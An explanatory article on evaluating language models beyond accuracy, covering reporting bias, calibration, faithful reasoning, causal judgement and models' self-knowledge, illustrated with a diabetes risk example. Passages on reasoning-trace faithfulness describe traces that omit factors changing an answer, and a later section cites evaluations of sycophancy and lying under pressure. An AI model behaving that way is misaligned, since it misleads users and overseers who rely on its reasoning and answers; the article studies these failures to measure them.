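# Testing language models for awareness of biased samples, calibrated confidence, legible reasoning and causal judgement

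## What the four tests ask and why accuracy does not answer them

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Comparisons between models usually rest on aggregate accuracy, the share of benchmark questions answered correctly. Anyone who relies on a model's answers has reason to ask four other things: whether the model can identify how its data are skewed, whether its confidence matches its success rate, whether its written reasoning shows what produced the answer, and whether it separates correlation from causation.

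Suppose a woman of 52 asks a model for her risk of developing diabetes within ten years. She has a body mass index of 31 and a waist of 92 cm. She takes tablets for high blood pressure, and her mother has diabetes. She exercises and eats vegetables every day, and she has never had a high blood-glucose reading. Doctors have a questionnaire for this, the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC). Cabrera-Rode, Díaz-Díaz and colleagues (2024) reprint its points in *FINDRISC modified for Cuba as a tool for the detection of prediabetes*: 2 for her age, 3 for her body mass index, 4 for her waist, 2 for the tablets and 5 for her mother. Her total is 16, and a total between 15 and 20 means a risk of 33%. If the model answers 33%, a benchmark would mark it correct, but the model could still fail all four tests.

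### From a text sample to an assistant

Developers build a model in stages. They start with text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they clean this text, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and try to balance the topics. The result is a sample of what people have written, shaped by both the writers and the filters. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) to reduce its errors on this sample. This produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a model learns as the distribution of language in the corpus, which is roughly which strings of text occur and how often.

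That distribution covers texts, but the patient's question is about people. Writers do not report on diabetics in proportion to their numbers. The gap between how often something is written about and how often it happens is called reporting bias. Pretraining does nothing to close this gap, since a base model that matched its corpus perfectly would reproduce it.

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. After the words "her ten-year risk is about", the token "33" might have a probability of 0.6 and "17" a probability of 0.2. For an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, the probabilities multiply:

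p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.36. Every further token shrinks the product, so long answers would always look doubtful. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) correct for this by taking the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens, and they use the result, here about 0.71, as the confidence.

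A token probability measures how likely a wording is, not how likely a claim is to be true. If a model divides its probability between "33%" and "one in three", each phrase has a lower probability than the answer they share. Some services also return only the most likely alternatives. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) treats such a response as a partial record and keeps the unreturned probability as missing information. If a service returns no probabilities, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) do in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*.

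A base model continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the result. The token probabilities then reflect the rewards as well as the corpus, so a tester who finds a skewed estimate in the assistant cannot tell from the estimate alone which stage of training caused it.

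Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. For the patient, the model might list the five items, add them up to 16 and look up the band. The model produces both the trace and the answer token by token, and each token depends on the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt and on computation inside the network that never appears as words, so readers cannot assume the trace is a log of what happened.

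### What an accuracy score keeps

An accuracy benchmark compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with one reference answer each, then averages the scores. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a typical example. Yang and Hou gave several models 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions, and prompted them to reason first and finish with a line that begins "FINAL:". A script extracts the last such line or, if there is none, the last boxed expression. It checks that a multiple-choice answer is one of the options, and it applies rules to recognise different forms of the same mathematical expression. An answer that matches the reference scores 1, and anything else scores 0.

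Leaderboards often average scores a second time, across benchmarks. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does this in its accuracy table, averaging within each benchmark and then averaging those means. Every benchmark therefore has equal weight, so a question from a short benchmark counts for more than a question from a long one.

Yang and Hou point out that a response can score zero because it hits its length limit before reaching an answer, ends normally without an answer the script can read, or gives a wrong answer. These failures need different remedies, so Yang and Hou record how each response ended before anyone judges whether it was correct.

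A score of one leaves out as much as a score of zero, starting with how confident the model was. A model that gave "33" a probability of 0.95 and a model that wavered between 33 and 17 get the same point for the patient's question. Worse, the usual scoring penalises models for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty and never makes things up, and a Model B that is similar except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher, because "I don't know" gets nothing and a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets a tenth of a point on average. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks whose scoring rules Kalai and colleagues list give no credit for declining to answer.

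The score also doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The model may have added up the points, recalled a web page about a similar patient, or picked up a hint in the question. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, describes a benchmark score as a mixture of recalling a familiar pattern and constructing an answer from the mechanism a problem is about. The experimenters separate the two by adding a red herring to the problem without changing the verified answer or the worked solution.

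A tester could grade the reasoning trace along with the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) proposes a similar method for existing benchmarks, which samples several traces per problem, keeps those in which the model's token probabilities are highest, and scores the quality of their reasoning. This gives information that accuracy leaves out, but it does not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a good argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

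Accuracy also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. If half of a hundred causal claims are justified, a model that accepts every claim and a model that rejects every claim both score 50%, even though they fail on opposite cases. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, therefore reports acceptance of valid claims and rejection of invalid ones as separate figures.

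The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names other problems with benchmarks: outdated tests, tests on a narrow set of tasks, and contamination, which means that the model has trained on the test questions. Fresh and broader questions would fix those problems, but the score would still omit the model's confidence, how it reached its answers and the type of failure, because marking answers right or wrong and then averaging the results removes that information.

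### What the four tests compare instead

Each of the four tests sets something the model produces against a standard that an answer key does not contain.

| Property tested | What the model produces | What the tester compares it with | What the tester needs beyond an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of skewed data | An estimate of how common something is | The share in a reference population | A census or representative survey of a named population |
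| Calibrated confidence | A stated probability of being right | How often answers with that probability are right | A confidence for every answer, and many answers |
| Faithful reasoning | A trace and an answer | The trace and answer after one controlled change to the prompt | A second prompt that differs in one known respect |
| Causal judgement | A conclusion about cause and effect | A known causal structure | The structure behind each case, and the error it invites |

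To test whether the model recognises a biased sample, the patient could ask whom the 33% describes. *The diabetes risk score* (2003) followed a random sample of Finns aged 35 to 64, none on diabetes drugs at the start, for ten years and counted new cases of drug-treated type 2 diabetes from a national register. So the figure describes Finns of that age and leaves out people who manage the disease by diet alone. Cabrera-Rode and colleagues stress that the score needs validating before anyone uses it in another population. If the patient lives in Havana, a model that repeats 33% without mentioning Finland matches the answer key but fails to tell the patient that the figure may not apply to them.

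A tester can get a checkable number by asking a model what share of American women of a given age and weight have diabetes. Plečko and colleagues use a similar question to distinguish factual knowledge, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge, where the right answer is a distribution over people. They check answers against ten public datasets on the US population. In the datasets with individual records, each record has a weight, which is the number of people in the country whom that person represents. Without these weights, a survey can be as skewed as the model. In related tests, a model must describe the bias in its own training data or detect a biased sample that a user provides.

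Confidence is a second probability, and it is easy to confuse with the first. The 33% concerns the patient's future. If the model adds that it is 90% sure of this figure, the 90% concerns whether its answer is right. One correct answer cannot show whether 90% was the right confidence. The tester has to collect many answers given with the same confidence and count how many are right. Calibration is the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% will get from five to nine of them right about 92% of the time, so a tester with only ten answers can hardly distinguish it from a poorly calibrated one. The tester must also say where the confidence came from, because a model may do well on one source and badly on another. Tao and colleagues list five sources: token probabilities, the network's internal states,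 agreement among repeated answers, a number the model writes down, and hedging words such as "probably".

Checking the written reasoning requires an experiment. Suppose the trace gives 2 points for the blood-pressure tablets. The tester deletes the tablets from the prompt and runs the question again. The total should fall to 14 and the risk to 17%. If the model still answers 33%, the sum in the first trace probably did not determine the answer, unless the model made an arithmetic mistake the second time. The opposite check is to add something irrelevant, such as a remark that a neighbour guessed one in two. If the answer jumps to 50% and the trace never mentions the neighbour, the trace has left out a factor that changed the answer, so it is unfaithful, however legible it may be. Whether a reader could still detect the neighbour's influence from the trace is a question of monitorability.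 The tester does not need to know the true risk to run the neighbour check, but must repeat it, because a model's output can vary between runs of the same prompt. Yang and Hou warn that the output of hosted models may vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make it repeatable.

Finally, the patient notices that without the tablets she would have 14 points, and asks whether she should stop taking them to bring her risk down to 17%. The points cannot answer that. *Evaluation of Finnish Diabetes Risk Score in Screening Undiagnosed Diabetes and Prediabetes* explains that they reflect the increase in risk associated with each answer in a regression on the original cohort. They predict who will fall ill, but not the effect of an intervention such as stopping the tablets. People take these tablets because they have high blood pressure, and whatever raised it, such as excess weight, may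 also lead to diabetes. Because of this common cause, or confounder, the score cannot show whether the tablets themselves affect the risk.

To mark the model's reply, the tester needs to know the causal structure, which can come from an experiment, a simulation the tester wrote, or cases that experts have worked out in advance. Geng and colleagues use expert cases, each with a scenario, a claim, the correct verdict, the reason for it and a label for the kind of trap. If the claim concerns an intervention, the case also records what information is missing and which question would resolve the matter. A reply that more research is needed earns credit only if it names the threat to the claim and what would resolve it. The patient's model would have to point to the reason for the prescription, ask for evidence comparing similar people with and without the tablets, and not endorse the drop to 17%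 without that evidence.

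## Testing whether a model knows how often things occur in a population

Reporting bias makes text a skewed sample of the world. Gordon and Van Durme measured this skew in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although everybody breathes and very few people commit murder. Phrases such as "my eyes" appeared about 390 times as often as phrases such as "her spleen". Being late came up fifteen times as often as being on time.

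Official statistics give the real frequency of crashes. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 (counting any event that damaged the plane) and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. There were about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text covers more than one country and one year, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

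Gordon and Van Durme attribute the skew to writers leaving out what readers can take for granted and dwelling on what they themselves find interesting or valuable. For example, a writer will mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow. The size of the skew also varies between genres, so no single correction factor would undo it.

A language model could in principle estimate frequencies better than a count of phrases, because it could also learn from what text implies. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs without stating it. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi found that the pretrained models of that time estimated the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned events better than phrase counts did. However, the models also overestimated very rare events, which amplified the bias already in their training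 text. Those models are now outdated, but the mixed result shows why testers have to measure a model's estimates rather than deduce them from the corpus.

### A benchmark built from US surveys

Plečko and colleagues turned their ten US datasets into 169 tasks. The datasets include the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a telephone survey on health, a survey on drug use and the FBI's arrest statistics. Each task concerns how an outcome Y is distributed among people who share characteristics X. In 75 tasks, X is a single characteristic, such as age group in a task about diabetes. In the other 94, Y is a yes-or-no outcome and X combines two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income.

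Plečko and colleagues calculate the true shares for the 75 simpler tasks by counting. For the 94 harder ones, they fit a statistical model to the survey records and use its predictions for records outside the fitting data, so the "true" values in those tasks are themselves estimates.

They ask each question in two ways. The first is about an individual, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options A for yes and B for no. The tester reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters and rescales them to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.01 and B has 0.03, the model's estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Because a model may assign a higher probability to one letter whichever answer it labels, the tester repeats the question with the labels swapped and averages the results.

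The other way is to ask the model for the probability directly. The model chooses among 22 options: exactly 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points, and exactly 100%. The tester takes the option with the highest token probability and converts a band to its midpoint, so "10%–15%" becomes 12.5%. Plečko and colleagues asked only this kind of question of models that do not provide token probabilities, because counting repeated answers about individuals would have cost too much.

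The main results cover open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, such as Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini took 63 of the 94 harder tasks. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best averages were:

| Way of asking | One characteristic (75 tasks) | Two to five characteristics (94 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| About an individual | 22 | 17 |
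| For a probability | 41 | 33 |

### What a score of 50 means

The scores rest on a distance between the true shares P and the model's shares P̃:

D = Σₓ P(x) · Σᵧ |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|

For each group x, the tester adds up the errors over all outcomes y, then averages these totals across groups, weighting each group by its size. With a yes-or-no outcome, every error counts twice, because a model that puts "yes" five points too high also puts "no" five points too low.

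The zero point, D₀, is the distance that a know-nothing rule would achieve. One such rule gives every outcome the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, there is also a rule that always answers 0% if the outcome affects at most half of the population, and 100% otherwise. Whichever rule comes closer to the truth sets D₀, and the score is

S = 100 · max(1 − D/D₀, 0)

A model scores the full 100 if its distance is so small that it could be due to chance in who took the survey. The examples below ignore this margin.

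Suppose 10% of every group has diabetes. Always answering 50% gives a distance of 0.8, and always answering 0% gives |0.1 − 0| + |0.9 − 1| = 0.2. The zero point is therefore 0.2. A model that answers 15% has a distance of 0.1 and scores 50. A model that answers 20% has a distance of 0.2 and scores 0, the same as a model that has never heard of diabetes and answers 0%. The same five-point error can earn very different scores at other rates:

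| True rate | Model's answer | Distance D | Zero point D₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The five-point bands distort the score further. At a true rate of 10%, the closest midpoints are 7.5% and 12.5%, so no model can score more than 75 when asked for a probability. At a true rate of 1%, every option scores 0, because even the correct band's midpoint of 2.5% is further from the true rate than 0% is. Anyone who uses this benchmark for rare outcomes should report the raw distance next to the score.

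### Whether low scores show that the knowledge is missing

The benchmark paper's abstract claims that language models do not contain knowledge of such distributions. The results section says, more cautiously, that scores above zero suggest some access to that knowledge. The cautious wording fits the results better, because a model with no information about the population should do no better than the know-nothing rules.

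A third rule, which gives every group the true average for the whole population, shows how little knowledge a model needs to score well, though. Suppose diabetes affects 5% of a younger group and 15% of an older group of the same size. Answering 10% for both gives a distance of 0.1 against a zero point of 0.2, so a model could score 50 without knowing which group is more at risk. This rule averages 46 on the 63 tasks that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini took. Plečko and colleagues report that if it set the zero point, the scores of all the models they tested would fall to nearly zero. The national average would therefore have been a better guide to a particular group's risk than any of these models.

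The models may still know something about differences between groups. A model that answers 15% for the younger group and 25% for the older one has the difference exactly right, but it scores 0 because both figures are ten points too high. The average rule takes the correct level from the survey. One combined score cannot show whether a model has the level or the pattern wrong. The scores do support the conclusion that these models' estimates were too inaccurate to use without checking. Plečko and colleagues go further and question the models' causal conclusions.

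They also tried two remedies. One was web search, which they gave to GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0. It scored 0 again on all 11. The tasks concerned health insurance, smoking and marijuana use, broken down by two or three characteristics, and published tables for such combinations may be hard to find. But the score cannot fall below zero, so search may have improved the answers without making them good enough to score above 0. With a zero point of 0.2, a model whose distance drops from 0.6 to 0.25 scores 0 both times.

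The other remedy was training on text without reporting bias. Plečko and colleagues drew people at random from the drug-use survey and had a language model write a short story about each, mentioning every recorded habit. They did the same with the health survey, producing 2,500 stories per survey, with habits and illnesses in roughly their true proportions. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. When asked for probabilities, neither model improved on any of the tasks with several characteristics, and results on the simpler tasks were mixed. The skew of the text may therefore not be the only obstacle. However, 2,500 stories are very few compared with a pretraining corpus, and they contain only a handful of people for most combinations of five characteristics.

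### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The best averages nearly doubled when the question asked for a probability instead of an individual's answer. One explanation is that a model asked about an individual gives its best guess. If most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, "no" is the best single answer, and a model that puts all its probability on "no" scores 0 even if it could state the correct percentage.

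Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this explanation directly. A model describes a distribution by writing the percentages in one answer, and samples from it by giving one outcome per call, so the outcomes of many calls should match the percentages. In 200 separate calls, they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to produce A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. The model answered A every time. When they asked it for the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

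They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If the target is 70/30 and the model answers 100/0, this is ½ · (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.30. That is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In this case, 30 of every 100 As would have to become Bs. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For a single group, Plečko and colleagues' distance is twice as large because they leave out the factor of one half, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

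Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more varied, does not solve the problem. Temperature divides the gap between the logarithms of two probabilities. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o's gap between A and B was 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of 0.85. Shrinking the gap that far takes a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

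Spelling out a procedure doesn't help either. Jang and colleagues told the model to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number fell below 0.7. The model followed the rule, but its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. It also favored certain numbers when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, choosing 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

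Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published a version from each stage of its training, which let Jang and colleagues follow the sampling error over five stated targets:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
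| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 0.442 |

More training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on programming text, without instructions, sampled about as well as its base model (an error of 0.168 against 0.203), whereas the assistant version had an error of 0.540. Assistant versions may do worse because post-training usually rewards a single best answer, so always repeating that answer earns the most reward. But the base models were not reliable samplers either, and these comparisons used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights. Plečko and colleagues, by contrast, found that assistant versions matched or beat their base models on US survey questions. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since base models follow bare instructions poorly and Jang and colleagues gave theirs three worked examples first.

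In the tests so far, the prompt stated the target percentages, so a model that read "70% A, 30% B" could report 70% and 30% by copying them. The low error for describing these targets, about 0.03 on average, is therefore no evidence that the model knows how often anything occurs in a population. To test for that knowledge, the model has to be asked for percentages that the prompt doesn't give.

### Simulated survey respondents

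Opinion surveys provide such a test, and the difference between sampling and describing matters in practice there because some researchers use language models in place of human respondents. They write a persona, which is a short description of a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party, and have the model answer a survey question as that person. They then count the answers over many personas. Tests of whether models match public opinion go back to 2023, when *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al.) compared models' answers with Pew Research Center surveys and found a skew towards the views of particular groups. The models have since changed, but the paper's question set, OpinionQA, is still in use.

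Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 personas. The pooled answers differed from the Pew results by an average total variation distance of 0.46. Asking the model once per question for the population's distribution of answers, without personas, reduced the error to 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48). The personas failed because their answers varied too little. When asked the same question 50 times as the same persona, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, whereas real people who fit one description, such as conservative farmers, disagree with one another.

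Describing seems to be more accurate than sampling even where the model doesn't know public opinion well. Jang and colleagues checked the 25 questions on which GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, and sampling was still less accurate (0.49 against 0.34).

An error of 0.22 is still considerable, since about a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the population. It is also measured across the whole population, so it reveals little about whether the model can tell groups apart. For researchers who need individual answers, Jang and colleagues recommend varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which reduced the error of the pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Where the percentages are enough, a model can state them and an ordinary random-number generator can draw answers from them.

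### Results on newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests with stated targets on five more models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The failure persisted, but its severity varied considerably. When asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time. GPT-5.4 chose 73, its most frequent choice, in only 11% of calls, and its average sampling error over five targets was about 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. All five models could describe the targets almost perfectly, but they could do this by copying.

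Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard probability distributions. When the models gave one number per call over 1,000 calls, 10 of the 11 failed a statistical test on every distribution. When they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, where each number can make up for earlier ones, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions. A test with 1,000 draws will reject even modest deviations, so a sample that fails may still be useful. But some deviations were large. Zhao and colleagues also had six of the models write descriptions of people for an image generator, with census shares in the prompt. The target was 49.5% men, but GPT-4o described men 75% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 2.8% of the time. The target for Hispanic people was 20%, but GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person.

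The most recent evidence on models' knowledge of groups comes from *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026). The study uses the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions, and divides respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Seven current models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust as if they were members of these groups. The older Mixtral 8x7B served as a reference.

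Da Silva and colleagues score accuracy, adaptability and structure separately. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a group's real and simulated answers. The distance takes the order of the options into account: on a four-point scale, moving everyone by one step gives a distance of a third, and moving everyone from one end to the other gives a distance of one. Adaptability compares how much the groups differ from one another in the simulation and in the survey. Structure is a rank correlation that shows whether the same pairs of groups are far apart in both. A model that gives all groups the national average can have high accuracy, but its adaptability and structure are zero. Because structure uses only the distances between groups, a model that swapped the answers of the happiest and unhappiest groups could still score high on it if the remaining groups lay halfway between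 them, and only accuracy would show the error.

Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of reading the answers, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. The simulated groups' answers were fairly close to the real ones on average, but the differences between simulated groups bore almost no relation to those in the survey. Training on survey answers from Mexico moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average but did not improve their overall score on the Mexican groups. The medians mostly reflect open models with 2 to 31 billion weights, many of them specially trained on German or Mexican data. GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for only 4 of the 164 combinations, so the medians are weak evidence of how it performs.

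A low structure score may also have more than one cause. Da Silva and colleagues used token probabilities or sampled answers, and Jang and colleagues found that post-training distorts both. GPT-4o's personas did reflect some real differences. On 25 OpinionQA questions, the gap between its simulated Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.57 with the real gap, and the correlation rose to 0.68 when the wording and the order of the options varied. But party is an unusually well-known division, and a model may do worse on, say, widowed and married people in the same country. To find out whether a model lacks the knowledge or only fails to show it in simulated answers, a tester would have to ask the same model to state the percentages for each group and compute the structure score from those.

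## Testing whether a model can describe the bias in its own training data

A model that estimates population rates badly would do less harm if it could warn people how its training data are skewed. A chatbot asked about this might answer that its data are mostly in English and overrepresent wealthy countries. That answer is plausible, but almost any other chatbot could give it just as plausibly, so it is poor evidence that the model has any information about its own data.

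A model could produce such a reply in three ways. It could repeat published descriptions of training corpora. It could infer the skew from its own behaviour, for example from a record of its answers in which every imagined patient is American. Or training could have given it access to facts about that training, such as how much of the text came from news sites. Only the last two require knowledge of the model itself. To distinguish them from repetition, a tester needs questions whose correct answer for this model differs from the usual answer for language models.

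### What models report about their cutoff dates

One checkable fact about a model's data is the date on which they end. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and had an algorithm find the dates at which the quality of the answers dropped. They compared these dates with what the developers declared and what the models reported about themselves:

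| Model | Cutoff the model reports | Cutoff the developer declares | Cutoff from the news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B's early date may come from cautious post-training or from poor self-assessment. The model may also have learned the date from text about its predecessors, since September 2021 was the widely quoted cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT.

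The measured cutoff depends on the questions, however. On the news questions, Llama 3.3 had a cutoff of about October 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 70B version on dated US facts such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021. A model can evidently learn about the major events of a period without retaining details such as exchange rates.

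Qian and colleagues also had models choose a value and say whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5's claims understated what its training had taught it. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts in its knowledge score, which excludes those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, but it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. Of the facts it claimed not to know, it was right on 75% of those within the period it demonstrably knew about, compared with 33% of those after that period.

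### A proposed test against an open corpus

No published study appears to have compared a model's own estimates of how much of its corpus comes from each language, source or year with actual counts. Outsiders could not do the counting for most leading models. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training set. But the corpora of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older family of open models, are public, and the design proposed below uses them.

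The tester first measures how much of the training data comes from each language, source and year. For OLMo 2, the tester could draw a random 10% of the documents in its main pretraining mixture, as *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) does to count mentions of people and places. The tester then labels each document by language, source and year and adds up the tokens in each category. The questions have to name the training stage, because OLMo 2's developers changed the mixture during training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the middle stage reused some web text, academic papers and encyclopedia articles and added instruction data, mathematics and a question-and-answer site.

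Next, the tester asks the assistant version of OLMo 2 for the shares in its own corpus and for the shares in a typical language model's corpus. The tester also asks several other models about their own data and scores those answers against OLMo 2's corpus. Total variation distance works as the error measure here too. Suppose the true shares are 90% web pages, 6% academic papers and 4% code:

| Answer | Web | Papers | Code | Distance from the true shares |
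|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 about itself | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 about a typical model | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged | 72% | 16% | 12% | 0.18 |

In this invented example, OLMo 2 gets the order of the largest categories roughly right, but its answer about itself is the least accurate of the three, so the result would not be evidence of self-knowledge. For a positive result, its answers about itself would have to be more accurate than both controls across many questions, and match its own corpus better than they match Pythia's.

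Even then, the model might have been trained on a description of its corpus. Because the corpus is open, the tester can search it for such descriptions, and can also ask for shares that nobody has published, such as the share of documents that mention Portugal. Pythia seems to avoid the problem because its corpus, the Pile, stops in 2020, before anyone had published a description of the finished collection, but Pythia is a base model, not an assistant. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sampled 42,500 continuations from a small Pythia model. Only 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI, and none of those referred to Pythia. A question to Pythia about "your training data" would therefore probably not be about Pythia's data.

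In a more expensive version, the tester would train two copies of a model on mixtures that differ in one respect, such as 5% French text in one and 20% in the other, and give both the same post-training. If the 20% copy reports no more French than the 5% copy, the test has found no evidence that it has access to the difference. If it reports more, it might still be inferring this from its own output. To check, the tester could give a different model samples of both copies' output and see whether that model infers the difference equally well.

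### Predicting one's own behaviour

The closest evidence from a test with such controls concerns behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behave in nine evaluations, covering areas such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an airline's customer-service agent, then asked the models to predict the results. In the evaluation of sycophancy (giving in to the user), a model answers multiple-choice questions from a range of school and university subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The measured rate for each subject is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across subjects, so a model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

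The study covers twelve models by its own count, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but three of them appear twice, with and without reasoning. Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| Information given | Asked about itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record |
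| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of the error in individual answers, so comparing it with a single model's 0.24 is somewhat unfair. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. If the models had much self-knowledge, this gap should have been far wider.

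Low correlations can also result from noisy measurements. With 20 questions in a subject and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically miss by about 11 points, so even a model that knew its true rates exactly would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation that such a perfect predictor could expect is the noise ceiling. If V is the variance of the true rates across conditions and N is the variance of the measurement error, two independent measurements of the same rates correlate at V/(V + N), which is their reliability. A perfect predictor has no error of its own, so its correlation with one measurement is higher:

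ceiling = √(V/(V + N))

If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the achievable maximum. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the reliability by simulating repeat measurements from each observed rate and its number of trials, and exclude any combination of model and evaluation where it is below 0.5. For predictions from the exact items, the median correlation was 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the failure.

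A correlation can also be low because little of a model's behaviour is specific to it. If most models do badly on the same subjects, a description of AI models in general will predict any one model's results well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore correlate each model's rates with the average rates of the other models. They estimate the model-specific share of the variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is this correlation and c is the ceiling. If r = 0.4 and c = 0.8, the share is 75%. The estimated share was about 4% for accuracy by subject but reached about 97% for the airline agent, so the airline evaluations are much better for testing self-knowledge.

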